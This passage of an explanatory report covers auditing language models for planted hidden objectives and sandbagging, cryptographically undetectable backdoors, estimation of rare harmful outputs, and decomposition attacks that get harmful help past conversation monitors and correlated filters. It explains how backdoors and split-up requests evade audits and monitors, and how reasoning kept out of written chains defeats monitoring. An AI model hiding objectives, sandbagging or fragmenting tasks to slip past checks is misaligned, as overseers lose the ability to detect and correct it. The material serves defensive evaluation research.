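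An AI agent then received a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and had to predict whether the change would affect the behaviour. Access to activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders didn't improve its predictions. This held for both main target models and for agents based on models from three companies.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest why the same kinds of tools do better in auditing games. A planted quirk often shows up as a concept that is absent from the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as a parameter's name. The tools generally detected both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. The autoencoder's descriptions included that connection for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

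This is decent evidence against assuming that success in auditing games carries over to natural behaviour. It doesn't show that the tools would miss a natural hidden objective, because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task, and a hidden objective might well look out of place. The games are probably a better guide to a preference that the contractor planted through brief fine-tuning than to one that emerged by accident.

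*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that relies less on choosing the right inputs. The auditor trains a small random fraction of a model's adjustable parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in some situation tends to need less training to show it everywhere than a model that doesn't.

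The test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is known to claim on some prompts that it has run code when it hasn't. For this behaviour, training 5% of the parameters produced 64% of the effect of training them all. The figure was 0% for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in the model.

The chemistry company could train copies of its assistant to favour each of several suppliers and see whether the copies learned one preference unusually fast. The company wouldn't need to know which orders trigger the preference, but it would have to guess that the hidden objective concerned suppliers. The researchers haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

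### Anthropic's assessment in December 2026

For years, the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was to explain completely how a neural network works. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving more practical. Anthropic already bases production monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

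These tools are becoming more necessary because models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, which is easier than certifying a model in advance because investigators already have an input on which the model misbehaved. Even so, it isn't clear how much the tools add. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a model's behaviour, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

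### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose the chemistry company thinks there is a 20% chance that its contractor planted a preference, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. Let d be the audit's detection rate, and f its false alarm rate on innocent models. The odds of a hidden preference then change as they do after a red-team campaign: a clean audit multiplies them by (1 − d)/(1 − f), and an alarming one by d/f. With f at 20%, the results are:

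| Chance of a hidden preference | Audit detects 50% | Audit detects 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 20% | 20% |
| After a clean audit | 13.5% | 3.0% |
| After an alarming audit | 38% | 53% |

At 50% detection, a clean audit changes little. At 90% it is much more useful, but still leaves odds of 1 to 32. If wrongly trusting the model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the company needs odds of 1 to 100 or lower, so it would also need other evidence.

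The company also has to decide which column applies. Suppose half of the preferences that the contractor could have planted resemble the model organisms, and the audit finds 90% of those. The other half leave fainter traces, and the audit finds only 10% of them. Its overall detection rate is 50%, even though it scored 90% in the game. Repeating the audit with the same tools wouldn't help much, as with red teams that all know the same attacks. A flawed model would pass both audits 41% of the time, compared with 25% if every flaw had an independent 50% chance of detection each time.

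Auditors also need to measure the false alarm rate. The UK blue team suspected all three innocent models at first and still suspected two of them at the end. If an audit detected 90% of hidden preferences but had a false alarm rate f of 80%, an alarm would raise the chance that a model has a hidden preference only from 20% to 22%.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools can raise the detection rate, but no efficient audit can find every possible flaw if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for backdoors, hidden mechanisms that let someone with a secret key change a model's output by slightly altering the input. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm could plant a backdoor, then sell customers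 tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

Their first construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The malicious trainer builds the check into the model so that the output changes whenever the input carries a valid signature. Someone who can only query the model has no feasible way to find even one input on which it differs from the original. Red-teaming and test sets would therefore miss the backdoor. This guarantee doesn't cover an auditor who can read the weights, since they might notice the check.

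The second construction withstands an auditor who has both the weights and the training data. It applies to a training method called random Fourier features, which begins by drawing random numbers. The malicious trainer replaces those numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern and follows the rest of the method faithfully. If certain lattice problems used in cryptography are as hard as they seem, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one. A similar proof covers simple networks with one hidden layer.

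These results apply only when the trainer plants the backdoor deliberately and the auditor has limited computing power. The proof that covers weights applies to particular simple training methods, and other popular methods remain an open question. It therefore doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a modern language model. It also doesn't imply that ordinary training produces undetectable goals, since nothing in ordinary training selects numbers to conceal a pattern.

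How an attacker reaches the model also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. If training on these examples teaches the model to recognise a trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a trigger that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

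Kaneko's proof is less reassuring for an auditor than it sounds. It covers reconstructing the rule behind a trigger, not detecting that a model has a backdoor, and it assumes the defender already has representative examples of inputs that set the backdoor off. An auditor with no idea what the trigger is would have to find those examples first.

The chemistry company's contractor handed over finished weights, so it could have used any of these routes. A clean audit can't rule out a backdoor planted by a sufficiently skilled and malicious trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training process instead, for example by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. The company could also avoid the problem by doing the fine-tuning itself.

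### Which decisions an audit supports

A clean audit can help justify giving an agent standing permissions if the system also limits the damage a hidden preference could do, but it isn't enough on its own. For example, the chemistry company could have its ordering software collect quotes and reject any order that costs much more than the cheapest quote. Then even a 13.5% chance of a hidden preference might be acceptable.

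Auditors of an upgraded model can compare its activations with the old version's. Szablewski and colleagues generally got their best results with such a reference model. But if both versions favour the same supplier, the comparison may show nothing unusual.

Before releasing the weights, the company needs to know what the model can do, so it has to rule out sandbagging on its capability tests. Taylor and colleagues recommend training the model on correct answers from the same kind of test before measuring its ability. The company can then use the higher score without deciding whether the model was sandbagging. This worked for the game's password-locked models, but it might be harder to train sandbagging out of a model that does it to pursue a goal of its own.

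A reviewer should also ask what access the auditors had. Apollo Research, which tests models for AI developers, argues that outside evaluators should normally get the same access as a company's own evaluators, including access to activations and the ability to fine-tune the model. An outside audit conducted only through chat can't support a claim about what the activations contain.

If an audit raises an alarm, the auditors should use it to look for inputs on which the model misbehaves. If they find orders where the assistant repeatedly chooses the favoured supplier over a better offer, they have a reproducible failure, and the company no longer has to rely on the interpretability tool. If they find none, the 53% in the table is still a good reason to deny the assistant permission to place orders, but a poor basis for accusing the contractor.

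## Estimating rare failures across a whole deployment

A failure that is very unlikely in one answer can become nearly certain over millions of answers. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day. To judge a deployment, a developer therefore has to add up the risks of its inputs, including those too small for ordinary tests to measure.

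### Adding up per-input risks

Suppose a system receives the inputs x₁ to xₙ and samples each answer independently. The earlier formula for repeated tries at one input then becomes a product over all the inputs:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − ∏(1 − q(xᵢ)).

The expected number of failures is the sum of the separate probabilities, Σ q(xᵢ).

If a deployment handles a million requests, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the expected number of failures is 1, but the chance of at least one is 63%. Of all such deployments, 37% would have no failures and about a quarter would have two or more. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues treat the expected number of failures and the chance of at least one as roughly equal, but this works only when the expected number is far below 1. When the expected number is 0.01, for example, the chance of at least one failure is 0.00995.

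Ordinary tests are far less precise than this. A model that fails on none of 520 test prompts could still have a failure rate of 0.57%, or about 5,700 failures per million requests.

A few inputs can account for most of the sum. One request with q(x) = 0.5 adds as much to the expected number of failures as 500,000 requests with q(x) = one in a million. The developer therefore has to measure q(x) where it is tiny and allow for the rare inputs where it is large. A method that works well for the first task may not help with the second.

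The formulas count individual failing answers, so they leave out harm that someone causes by combining several safe answers. They also require q(x) for future inputs. Replayed conversations can substitute for these inputs if future traffic resembles past traffic.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, without using jailbreaks. The models' developers had trained them to refuse such requests. For each request, the researchers first collected one greedy answer, in which the model always chose its most likely next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one answer that a judging model scored as harmful.

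| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B seemed to refuse nearly every request, but with repeated sampling it gave a harmful answer to about three-quarters of them. With few samples per request, it gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but beyond about 1,000 samples it gave harmful answers to more. A company choosing between the two models would need to know how many times its users can retry a request.

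These percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the judge can make a mistake on any of the 10,000 samples. If the judge's false alarm rate were 1 in 10,000, a model that never failed would still appear to fail on 63% of requests.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Estimating a small probability by direct sampling takes many samples. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million samples. This precision can matter even among very reliable models, since the paper finds that the estimated failure rates of models with accuracies above 99.9% differ by a factor of up to 2.4.

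Importance sampling reduces the cost by sampling from an altered model that fails more often, then correcting for the alteration. Let P(y|x) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to input x, and A(y|x) the probability that the altered model does. Angell and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They create an unsafe version of the model by steering its activations. They calculate the difference between its average activations on unsafe and safe examples, then add a multiple of that difference while the model writes.
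2. They bring the unsafe version closer to the original, either by blending the two models' token probabilities or by letting the original take over after the first few tokens. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.
3. They sample answers from the altered model, and a judge marks each one as harmful or harmless.
4. They give each harmful answer the weight P(y|x)/A(y|x) and each harmless answer a weight of zero. The average weight is the estimate of q(x).

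Suppose only one of the chemistry assistant's possible answers leaks the recipe. The assistant gives that answer with probability 0.0001, and the altered version gives it with probability 0.2. A direct sample of 1,000 answers from the assistant has a 90% chance of containing no leak. The altered version would leak about 200 times in 1,000 answers, and each leak would have a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. The estimate is then 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the assistant's true leak probability.

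In Angell and colleagues' tests, this method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. But the comparison didn't test the method's estimates for the rarest failures, because it excluded requests on which 10,000 direct samples found no failure. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which most outside testers don't have.

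### When the estimate misses a way to fail

An altered model may fail in different ways from the original. For example, the original assistant might leak the recipe in prose once in a million answers and in verse nine times in a million, while the altered version leaks it in prose in 20% of answers but in verse only once in a billion. A sample of 1,000 answers from the altered version would almost certainly contain no verse leaks, so the estimate of the original's leak rate would be about 1 in a million, a tenth of the true value.

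The method is still unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average over many repetitions. But this is only because very rare, enormous overestimates offset the usual low ones. A single verse leak would have a weight of 9,000 and raise the estimate to about 9, even though a probability can't exceed 1. A company that ran the procedure once would almost certainly get the low figure.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) caution in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the usual check on importance sampling can miss this problem. The check measures how much the weights vary among the sampled answers. If the sample lacks a whole type of failure, those weights may vary so little that the estimate looks reliable.

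Their own method trains the altered model to produce the rare event more often, while penalising large departures from the original. They tested it on more than 300 events in two small models. For particular tokens that appear with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. They chose such simple events because they could calculate accurate reference probabilities for them. Nobody has such a reference for a recipe, which a model could write in countless ways. Even for the simple events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the 95th-percentile error on the smaller model averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16.

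Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They start many answers at once, pause them at intervals, and group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. They then copy answers in the groups that seem more likely to fail and drop some from the common groups, keeping each group's total weight the same.

For example, suppose the chemistry company starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01. At the first pause, 98 have begun to refuse and two have begun to comply. The company continues with 50 copies from each group. The complying group had a total weight of 0.02, so each of its 50 copies has a weight of 0.0004. If five of those copies end in the recipe and none of the refusing copies do, the estimated probability is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

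The estimate is unbiased no matter how the tester forms the groups, and the tester can reuse the same answers if the definition of failure changes later. But the method saves little if harmful answers look like harmless ones until the end.

### Small changes in wording

Even a perfect estimate of q(x) applies to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, not meant to get past refusals. The estimated risk often changed by several orders of magnitude between wordings. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in 8 million, but it rose to 28% when the request was reworded to ask for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances".

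The estimate of 1 in 8 million is too small to check by direct sampling, but higher estimates are easier to check. When Angell and colleagues directly sampled answers to rewordings with high estimates, harmful answers appeared after fewer tries, as expected from the estimates.

This sensitivity causes trouble when a developer adds up risks. Suppose the chemistry company estimates q(x) for 1,000 past attempts to get the recipe and finds an average of 1 in 2 million. Over a year's 12,000 attempts, it would expect 0.006 leaks, which is within its limit of a 1% chance of any leak. But perhaps 1 attempt in 5,000 uses a wording with q(x) = 0.01. Those attempts would add 0.024 expected leaks, four times as many as the company estimated for the whole year. Its sample of 1,000 had an 82% chance of containing no attempt with such a wording.

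Importance sampling would not have helped here, because it finds rare answers to the inputs the company chose but cannot supply the dangerous inputs the company left out.

### Forecasting the worst input

Jones and colleagues use the highest values of q(x) in a small test to try to predict how high q(x) will get among many deployment inputs. They can do this even if the test had no failures, because some inputs still came closer to failure than others.

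They first convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log q(x)), which rises as q(x) rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of inputs that score above ψ. For the highest scores, they assume that

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

and they fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment of n inputs, the highest score should be roughly the one that 1 input in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) = 1/n and solving gives

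ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a, and therefore qₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

The printed equation has the wrong sign in front of b. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, which makes the line above approximately straight.

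If we write q(x) as a power of 10, the assumption means that each tenfold increase in the number of inputs shrinks the exponent by the same proportion. Suppose 1 test input in 100 reaches q(x) = 10⁻⁸ and 1 in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁶, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter. Then 1 in 10,000 should reach 10^−4.5, and 1 in 100,000 should reach about 10^−3.4, or 1 in 2,400. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 inputs is more than 400 times the highest value in a test of 1,000.

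To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest q(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

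This accuracy is useful if the forecast is far from the developer's limit. If the limit is 1 in a million, a forecast of 1 in a billion leaves a lot of room for error, but a forecast of 1 in 2 million leaves almost none. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, though, so some errors were much larger than a factor of ten.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because a model can compute that without repeated sampling. Safety depends on the probability that the model gives *any* useful instructions. In a smaller experiment that sampled answers and checked them for a key term, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the highest q(x) would exceed 0.5.

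Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates. The chance that at least one of n inputs has q(x) above a threshold t is

1 − (share of inputs with q(x) ≤ t)ⁿ.

They estimated the share from 30% of their reworded requests and predicted the worst risk among the other 70% fairly accurately. But the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and the random split probably put rewordings of the same request in both, so this was much easier than predicting the worst risk among a billion new messages.

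### What the forecast assumes about future inputs

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, and they note that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model. The forecast needs the distributions to match, but it can fail even when they do. If 1 input in 10,000 uses an unusual kind of jailbreak, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing it, while 100,000 deployment inputs would include about ten. If the sample misses it, the ten highest test scores all come from ordinary inputs, and the line fitted to them contains no information about the jailbreak.

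In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts that WildChat's maintainers had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. This is good evidence against relying on the forecast for natural traffic without a check, though an offensive first word is a much milder failure than a leaked recipe.

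They also show that when the line really is straight, the method tends to predict slightly too high a risk because of how it places the ten points. This may be part of why Jones and colleagues saw fewer underestimates than overestimates. A developer shouldn't treat this tendency to overestimate as a safety margin, because a curved tail or a missing kind of input can easily outweigh it.

Checking that test inputs resemble real traffic on average isn't enough either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by two common statistical measures while their worst inputs differ in risk by any amount. Their example adds a second, riskier kind of input that makes up only 2 in every N inputs, where N is the size of the deployment.

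It helps to assume, as with test sets, that no input is more than w times as common in deployment as in the test. The share of deployment inputs that exceed any given score is then at most w times the share in the test, so the company can forecast the worst score among w × n inputs instead of n. With w = 5 and 12,000 expected attempts, it would forecast the worst score among 60,000. The result still depends on the line staying straight that far out.

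Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst scores can be forecast more accurately. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test group and a large deployment group, forecast the deployment group's worst scores from the test group, and adjust the model to reduce the error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a version that changed the model very little reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

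Forecasting is useful partly because testers don't need to produce many severe failures. Deliberately running an unsafe version of an agent with access to real systems could be dangerous.

### Estimating a tiny average over inputs

Another approach is to estimate the average failure rate R(D) directly, even when it is too small for ordinary sampling to detect. Wu and Hilton introduced this problem for language models and called it low probability estimation. In their experiments, the model always output its most likely next token, so the only randomness came from the input. They drew inputs from eight formally defined distributions, such as strings of Python code tokens, and estimated how often the model's next token would be a particular target token.

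The models had only one to four layers, and the true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton obtained reference values by running about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the target, then weights each one by how likely it was under the original distribution.
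- Activation extrapolation predicts the rate from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. In the better version, the tester splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. From n real activations, this gives n² artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target.

Both approaches beat direct sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. Parulekar and Liu (2026) later re-examined that ranking in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no triggering input and gave an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know in practice.

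Parulekar and Liu compared the methods without that adjustment and added their own, which moves in stages through the model's activations towards those that produce the target. Their method usually did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally. Wu and Hilton's activation method did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. A company worried about a catastrophic leak might reasonably prefer Wu and Hilton's method, even though its estimates are less accurate. Parulekar and Liu stress that their own estimates are diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

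Outside testers can use a related method without seeing a model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model writes extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power. The method starts with 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 that produce the most extreme answers, and generates variations of those prompts whose answers are at least as extreme until there are 1,000 again. It repeats this until enough answers pass the chosen threshold, then multiplies the shares from each stage to get the estimate.

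With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the researchers kept the top tenth three times, after which 23.3% of the prompts led to answers of at least 6,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore 0.1³ × 0.233 = 0.000233, or about 1 in 4,300, and it took 3,700 calls to the model. For GPT-5.4 at xhigh reasoning effort and a threshold of 20,000 tokens, the estimate was 1.3%. The two estimates can't be compared directly because the thresholds and reasoning settings differ. A safety filter also blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude, so the Claude estimate applies to the model and filter together.

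These probabilities depend heavily on where the prompts come from. Eshra and colleagues assemble each prompt from tokens using the internal vocabulary map of a "surrogate" model. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B wrote at least 20,000 tokens in response to 54.5% of prompts based on its own map, but 0.93% of those based on a small Qwen model's. Across the experiments, changing the surrogate moved the estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. They therefore describe their figures as controlled reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

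### From a tiny average to the worst case

A tiny R(D) is weak evidence about inputs that D rarely produces. If R(D) is one in a billion, the model could still fail every time on an input that D produces once in a trillion draws, and an attacker can send that input on the first try.

Wu and Hilton propose closing this gap by making D wide enough to give every possible deployment input a nonzero probability. They have in mind a model that behaves well in training but badly when a cue indicates that it has been deployed. Testers might never reproduce that cue, but if D includes it, the bad behaviour adds to R(D), and a sufficiently sensitive estimate would detect it.

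Current methods are far from sensitive enough. Suppose the cue is a 20-token phrase and D produces each token in the right place with probability 1/100. The estimator would then have to distinguish a rate of 10⁻⁴⁰ from zero, while Wu and Hilton's benchmark only goes down to 10⁻⁹.

Accidental failures would also hide the cue's effect on R(D). If the model fails by chance on one input in a trillion, R(D) is about 10⁻¹² with or without the extra 10⁻⁴⁰ from the cue. Wu and Hilton therefore want a definition of catastrophe so strict that the model could never meet it by accident. For an agent, that might mean a long series of deliberate steps instead of one wrong command.

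The paper also suggests training the model to reduce the estimated probability. With importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train on them. This training can't fix a failure that the search never finds. Activation extrapolation doesn't need an example of a failing input, so training against its estimates might reduce failures that no search could find.

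To show that such an estimate is possible in principle, Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a kind of scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, but we can easily estimate the probability of that code by treating the outputs as random. Nobody has yet shown that this kind of reasoning works for rare, harmful behaviour in a large language model. Training could also lower the estimate without making the model safer, a risk that Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge for their own method. They recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training.

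## Why claims about single inputs and single safeguards may not add up

Adding up the risks of separate requests counts only the answers that are harmful on their own. Suppose no input can get the chemistry assistant to write out the recipe, so q(x) = 0 for every x. A user might still ask a series of questions that any chemistry student could ask, then work out the recipe from the answers. The claim that no input fails would be true, but it would be a mistake to conclude that nobody can get the recipe by using the assistant. A company can make similar mistakes when it multiplies the miss rates of two safeguards or judges an agent's actions one at a time.

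### Harmless answers that add up

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attackers who want the model to write something forbidden from attackers who want to learn something. Attackers of the second kind don't care whether any single answer breaks a rule, so counting forbidden answers won't detect them.

The researchers measured what an attacker learned instead. A small language model gave its probability for the correct answer to a multiple-choice question about hazardous biology or chemistry. It then broke the question into innocent-looking ones, put those to a larger model behind a safety filter, and used the replies to answer the original question again. If the probability it gives the correct answer moves from p₀ to p₁, the leakage is

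p₁ × log(p₁/p₀).

A rise from 25% to 90% is a leakage of 1.15. On biology questions, this method leaked about twice as much as a standard jailbreaking method with both attacking models tested, and it set off the filter less often. On chemistry questions, the advantage was statistically significant for only one of the two models.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove that if the expected leakage from any one answer is at most ε, then k answers leak at most kε, plus a term for dependence between the answers. That term is zero if, for example, the model always gives the same answer to the same question. An attacker who goes from 25% confidence to certainty gains 1.39 nats of information. If ε = 0.01 and the dependence term is zero, the bound no longer rules this out after about 139 questions.

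The company could lower ε by withholding answers at random, but ordinary customers would lose answers too. If one answer can leak up to 0.5, and the company wants 100 answers to leak at most 0.5 in total, it can return only 1 answer in 100.

### What a monitor of the whole conversation can guarantee

In what La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call a mosaic attack, every message and answer is harmless alone but the conversation as a whole is harmful. They prove in *Reflections and Fragments* that a monitor that reads only the most recent messages can't, in general, detect these attacks.

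Two conversations can differ only in their first message, yet answering the last message completes the harm in one and is harmless and useful in the other. Once the first message is too old to be included in the monitor's input, the monitor receives the same input in both conversations, so the system must answer with the same probability p in both. Preventing all harm requires p = 0, which means the harmless user is refused too. The same argument applies if the monitor receives any fixed number of recent messages, as long as the conversation is longer than that.

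La Malfa and colleagues propose a "watchman", a running record that the system updates at every turn. They call a history unsafe to answer if answering now could complete some harm even when the system refuses everything afterwards. The system refuses whenever the record shows an unsafe history, and otherwise answers. This works because the last message the system answered was safe to answer and the system refused everything after that, so the conversation can't have ended in harm.

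This guarantee of safety and usefulness rests on four assumptions:

- Refusing every message never completes a harm.
- The record never confuses an unsafe history with a safe one.
- Whenever a harmless user needs an answer, giving it is safe.
- If several harmless users' histories look the same in the record, one answer can help them all.

The first two are enough for safety, and the others make the system useful as well. The third is hard to accept for the chemistry assistant, because a student and a poisoner could send the same messages in the same order. The company would then have to refuse the student or help the poisoner.

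Real monitors also make mistakes. Let δ_FN be the worst-case miss rate, meaning the highest chance, over all unsafe histories, that the monitor calls the history safe. Let δ_FP be the worst-case false alarm rate, the highest chance that it calls a history risky when a harmless user needs an answer. For a conversation of N turns, La Malfa and colleagues prove that

P(harm) ≤ N × δ_FN, and

helpfulness ≥ (1 − δ_FP) × the helpfulness of a perfect watchman.

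The first bound assumes that refusals are safe and that any randomness in the monitor's verdicts is drawn independently at each turn. The second also assumes that a perfect watchman exists, that a harmless user's messages don't depend on the replies, and that a conversation's helpfulness is the sum of the helpfulness of its turns. If δ_FN is 0.001, a 40-turn conversation has at most a 4% chance of ending in harm. To bring that upper bound below 1 in 1.2 million, δ_FN would have to be below 1 in 48 million.

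As with a filter on single answers, the average miss rate on a test set can't be used in place of the worst-case miss rate, δ_FN. If the monitor always misses even one unsafe history, δ_FN is 1 and the bound is useless.

Even a perfect record can take a lot of computation to use. Tracking m possible fragments takes up to 2^m states, although each state fits in m bits. The harder part may be deciding whether a new message completes a harmful combination with some of the N items in the record. If the system can only query an oracle about one combination at a time, this can take 2^N queries. It takes only one if adding items never makes a harmful collection harmless. That condition seems plausible for the recipe, since someone who knows the recipe still knows it after learning more chemistry.

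The researchers trained defending models against attackers that split up their requests. On held-out attacks, the attackers' success rate fell from 17.0% to 7.7% for a Qwen model and from 63.0% to 48.5% for a Gemma model. Both models also refused more harmless requests, with Gemma's refusal rate on one benchmark rising from 0.1% to 10.6%. The training helped, but both models remained far from the theorem's zero failures.

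### Several accounts and several models

La Malfa and colleagues show that attackers who coordinate fully can be treated as one attacker. The paper's guarantee then applies only if the watchman sees the group's joint history, which a company doesn't have if it keeps a separate record for each account.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against thirty targets. They split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless, and Anthropic discovered the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

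To study such attacks, Brown and colleagues had one model plan how to solve hacking exercises and hand out pieces of the work to other agents, which didn't know its purpose. The planning model could solve none of the exercises alone but solved 37% to 40% of them this way. A standard monitor, which reads one agent's context at a time, caught about 20% of these distributed attacks but nearly all attacks that split the task within a single context.

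Their own monitor groups similar requests from different accounts. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together. The monitor caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than the standard one did, with almost no delay for 99% of traffic. But the tests used only 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and the advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The chemistry company receives 10,000 messages for every attempt to get the recipe, so it would have to test such a monitor at that ratio.

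Even a monitor that covers every account has access only to what the company controls, so it misses any questions an attacker puts to another company's model. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes this limit in its definition of a system with several agents.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They gave the difficult but harmless part of a task to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful part to a weaker, more willing model. One task was to write working software with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither exceeded 3.3% alone. The difference is too large to dismiss, even though these models are old and GPT-4 judged the results.

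A developer's claim that its model never writes anything harmful can therefore be true even if the model makes attackers more successful. This effect can also grow without any change to the model if someone else releases a better model for attackers to combine with it.

### Two filters that miss the same cases

Suppose the chemistry company puts a second filter behind the first, and each misses 5% of recipes. If their errors are independent, 0.25% of recipes get past both. If they miss the same recipes, 5% still get past both.

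Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two safeguards that judge the same inputs. With miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their misses, the joint miss rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two filters each miss 5% of harmful cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, both filters will miss 2.15% of harmful cases, nearly nine times the 0.25% expected if the misses were independent. The company can measure this joint rate without estimating the correlation by running both filters on the same harmful cases and counting how many get past both. To support a claim that the joint rate is below 0.25%, it would need to test about 1,200 independent harmful cases and find that none get past both filters.

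Yang (2026) made such a count in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using 560 dangerous actions that an agent might propose, such as deleting a database. The safeguards were fixed rules that match patterns in the text and several language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
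| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

When one of these two judges missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. Yang calculates that the pair was equivalent to about 1.3 independent safeguards. Both judges came from the same vendor, but using judges from different vendors helped little.
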